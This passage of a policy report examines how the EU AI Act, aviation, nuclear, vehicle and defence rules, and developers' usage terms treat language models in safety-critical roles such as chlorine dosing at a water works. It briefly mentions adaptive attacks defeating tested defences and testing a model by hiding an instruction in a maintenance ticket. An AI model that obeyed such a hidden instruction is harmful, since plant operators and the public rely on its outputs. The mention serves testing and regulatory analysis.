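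Developers of general-purpose models must already keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data and tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. In October 2026 the European Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers to requests for information about their safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48. The requests didn't imply that any company had broken the law.

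A developer could meet all these duties with a model that doses chlorine badly. The Act addresses that problem in a second set of duties, for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI in products that need an outside assessment, such as lifts and medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, log its operation, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

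These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including water and electricity |
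| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the standards, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension. But a private utility that installs a system in November 2027 can keep it outside the Act until the system's design changes significantly. Updating the model could bring the system under the Act if the new version counts as a significant change.

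The same amendments redefined "safety component" to cover any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and any component whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't count. Suppose a company sells a model that sets chlorine targets and advertises it as a way to save chlorine. The advertised purpose suggests that the model isn't a safety component. But a wrong target can leave bacteria alive, which suggests that it is one, unless the company can argue that the shut-off removes the danger.

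The Commission's draft guidelines tend to support that argument. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists the guidelines' examples. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently. Nor is a tool that optimises a power grid while other equipment handles the core safety functions.

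This sensibly rewards a utility for keeping an independent shut-off. But it could also exempt the model behind the shut-off from the Act's testing and logging duties, even though a shut-off can't make up for an unreliable controller.

Two other conditions in the draft could exclude the water works. First, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, but badly disinfected water harms people without damaging the pipes. The software might still be covered by one of the six safety functions on the Commission's list, detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. Second, the utility must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive. A utility as small as Walkerton's might never receive that status, in which case the same software would fall outside this category.

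The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* seven weeks before legislators adopted the new definition, and the Commission invited comments until 23 July, so the final version may differ.

The amendments also affect who has to share information. If an engineering firm turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk chlorine controller, the firm takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the firm access for testing. This would partly solve the problem Feakins and colleagues found for carmakers, who can't see how a purchased model was trained.

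But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty by adding that prohibition to its terms of use. A developer that openly sells to plant builders can't opt out this way, because a separate rule requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

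### Aircraft, reactors and cars

EU legislators kept aircraft and cars largely outside the AI Act's direct requirements, and in July 2026 they did the same for machinery, such as factory robots. Specialist regulators handle the details, and most of them consider what a component does before they consider how it is built.

**Aviation.** The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first. It also warns engineers against describing AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with people. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The agency followed this with a proposal for formal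 specifications in November 2025. Under *Article 108* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, new EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. A language model with fixed weights would count as learned AI, but neither agency's document sets out a way for a manufacturer to certify one to fly an airliner alone.

**Nuclear power.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 grades AI by autonomy, from giving people insight to acting without human intervention. In 2024 the commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that also consider how serious a failure would be. A document assistant such as NIVA is near the bottom of both scales, and a model that moved a reactor's control rods would be at the top. The regulators didn't rule out such uses, but they expect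 stronger evidence as autonomy and consequences increase. For language models, that evidence is hardest to produce for the most autonomous and consequential uses.

**Road vehicles.** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This resembles the GAMAB principle, but it compares the car with a good driver instead of an average one. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety agency requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving and can order recalls. Much of the evidence therefore arrives after the cars are on the road. In the EU, Article 109 of the AI Act does for cars what Article 108 does for aircraft. A car that used a language model to choose manoeuvres would face the same basic tests as one with a smaller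 network.

### Weapons and the dispute over Claude

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, regulates autonomous weapons by function. Its Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. These weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

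The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It would let the department approve a language model that passed, whereas Cummings's proposed ban would exclude generative AI from weapons regardless of test results. Passing should be very hard, given how often adaptive attacks beat the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

In early 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over who should judge whether a model is ready. The department already used Claude and wanted permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

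Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception on 26 February. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. It argued that limits set by a supplier in a contract could put military operations and soldiers at risk.

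By their own accounts, neither side wanted Claude to control a weapon at the time. The department had a reasonable point that a government answerable to voters should decide how its forces fight. It is also hard to plan an operation around a supplier that may object. Anthropic knew more about how its model fails, and engineers routinely refuse to certify a part for loads it can't carry. If the department really didn't want such weapons, Anthropic's exception would have restricted it little. Permission for all lawful purposes would have let the department change its mind without asking Anthropic.

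On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case. Neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

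OpenAI reached its own agreement, which lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it may seem, because the department writes its own policy and the directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, not human control in every case. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which would keep them off the weapons themselves.

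The NSA, one of the department's combat support agencies, takes a view closer to Anthropic's. It helped write the April guidance that limits agents to low-risk tasks. In its announcement (2026), the NSA encourages defence organisations to adopt the guidance's cybersecurity measures, but this advice is also voluntary.

### What developers' terms permit

Developers' policies are stricter about industrial plants than most laws, but they vary widely. Meta's policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, prohibits uses that risk death or injury, such as operating critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Google's cloud terms have barred customers from using its services where a failure could be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage.

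OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Using a model to propose chlorine targets for an operator to approve would comply, but letting it set them alone at night probably wouldn't. The policy gives no standard for the review, so an operator who approved every target without checking it would seem to meet the requirement.

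Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans attacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids and water treatment plants. It requires human review for certain high-risk uses, such as legal, medical and insurance advice, but running a plant isn't on the list. On a plain reading, a utility could let Claude choose chlorine targets but couldn't use a much smaller Llama model for the same task, a difference that the models' reliability doesn't explain.

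These terms are also hard to enforce. A utility that downloads Llama can run it on its own computers, where Meta can't monitor its use. A company that sells access over the internet can inspect requests, but it may not recognise a chlorine controller from a stream of numbers and maintenance notes. The terms still help a developer argue in court that the customer was responsible. In the EU, a developer that clearly bans high-risk use also doesn't have to help anyone who ignores the ban, so the utilities that most need information about a model's failures may have no right to it.

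### Rules about technology and rules about function

The agencies' sentence about LLMs, Cummings's ban and the current edition of IEC 61508, which Lundteigen reads as not permitting AI, are all based on the kind of technology a system uses. The AI Act's high-risk category, Directive 3000.09 and the British law on self-driving vehicles depend mainly on what the system does and how well it does it.

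A rule about technology is easy to apply because an inspector can see whether a shut-off contains a language model without estimating how often it will fail. Such a rule makes sense while nobody can produce the evidence a function-based rule would require. But it can become outdated as models improve or cover harmless systems. A ban on AI, for example, would apply both to a chatbot and to a small network that recognises a stuck analyser.

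Rules based on a system's function avoid this problem and hold a new model to the same standard as the equipment it replaces. But they depend on suppliers describing that function honestly. A supplier that calls its controller a chlorine-saving tool has an incentive to believe that description, and regulators may not check it until something goes wrong.

Both approaches allow a model that advises an attentive operator at the water works. Both exclude one that replaces the shut-off, either because it is a language model or because nobody can show that it fails rarely enough. They differ on the supervisor, a model that sets chlorine targets and is backed by an independent shut-off. The security agencies would want a person involved and, ideally, no connection from the model back to the plant. The Commission's draft could leave the same system outside the high-risk category, so a European utility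 might comply with the AI Act while ignoring most of the agencies' advice.

Even when a rule is based on function, whoever checks the evidence has to understand the technology. A tester who knows only conventional controllers wouldn't think to test a model by hiding an instruction in a maintenance ticket. The 2026 amendments reflect this by requiring the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems to state which technologies they can assess, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including agents. However, suppliers of AI for water and electricity assess their own systems under the Act, so no outside specialist has to examine the chlorine controller before it goes into service.
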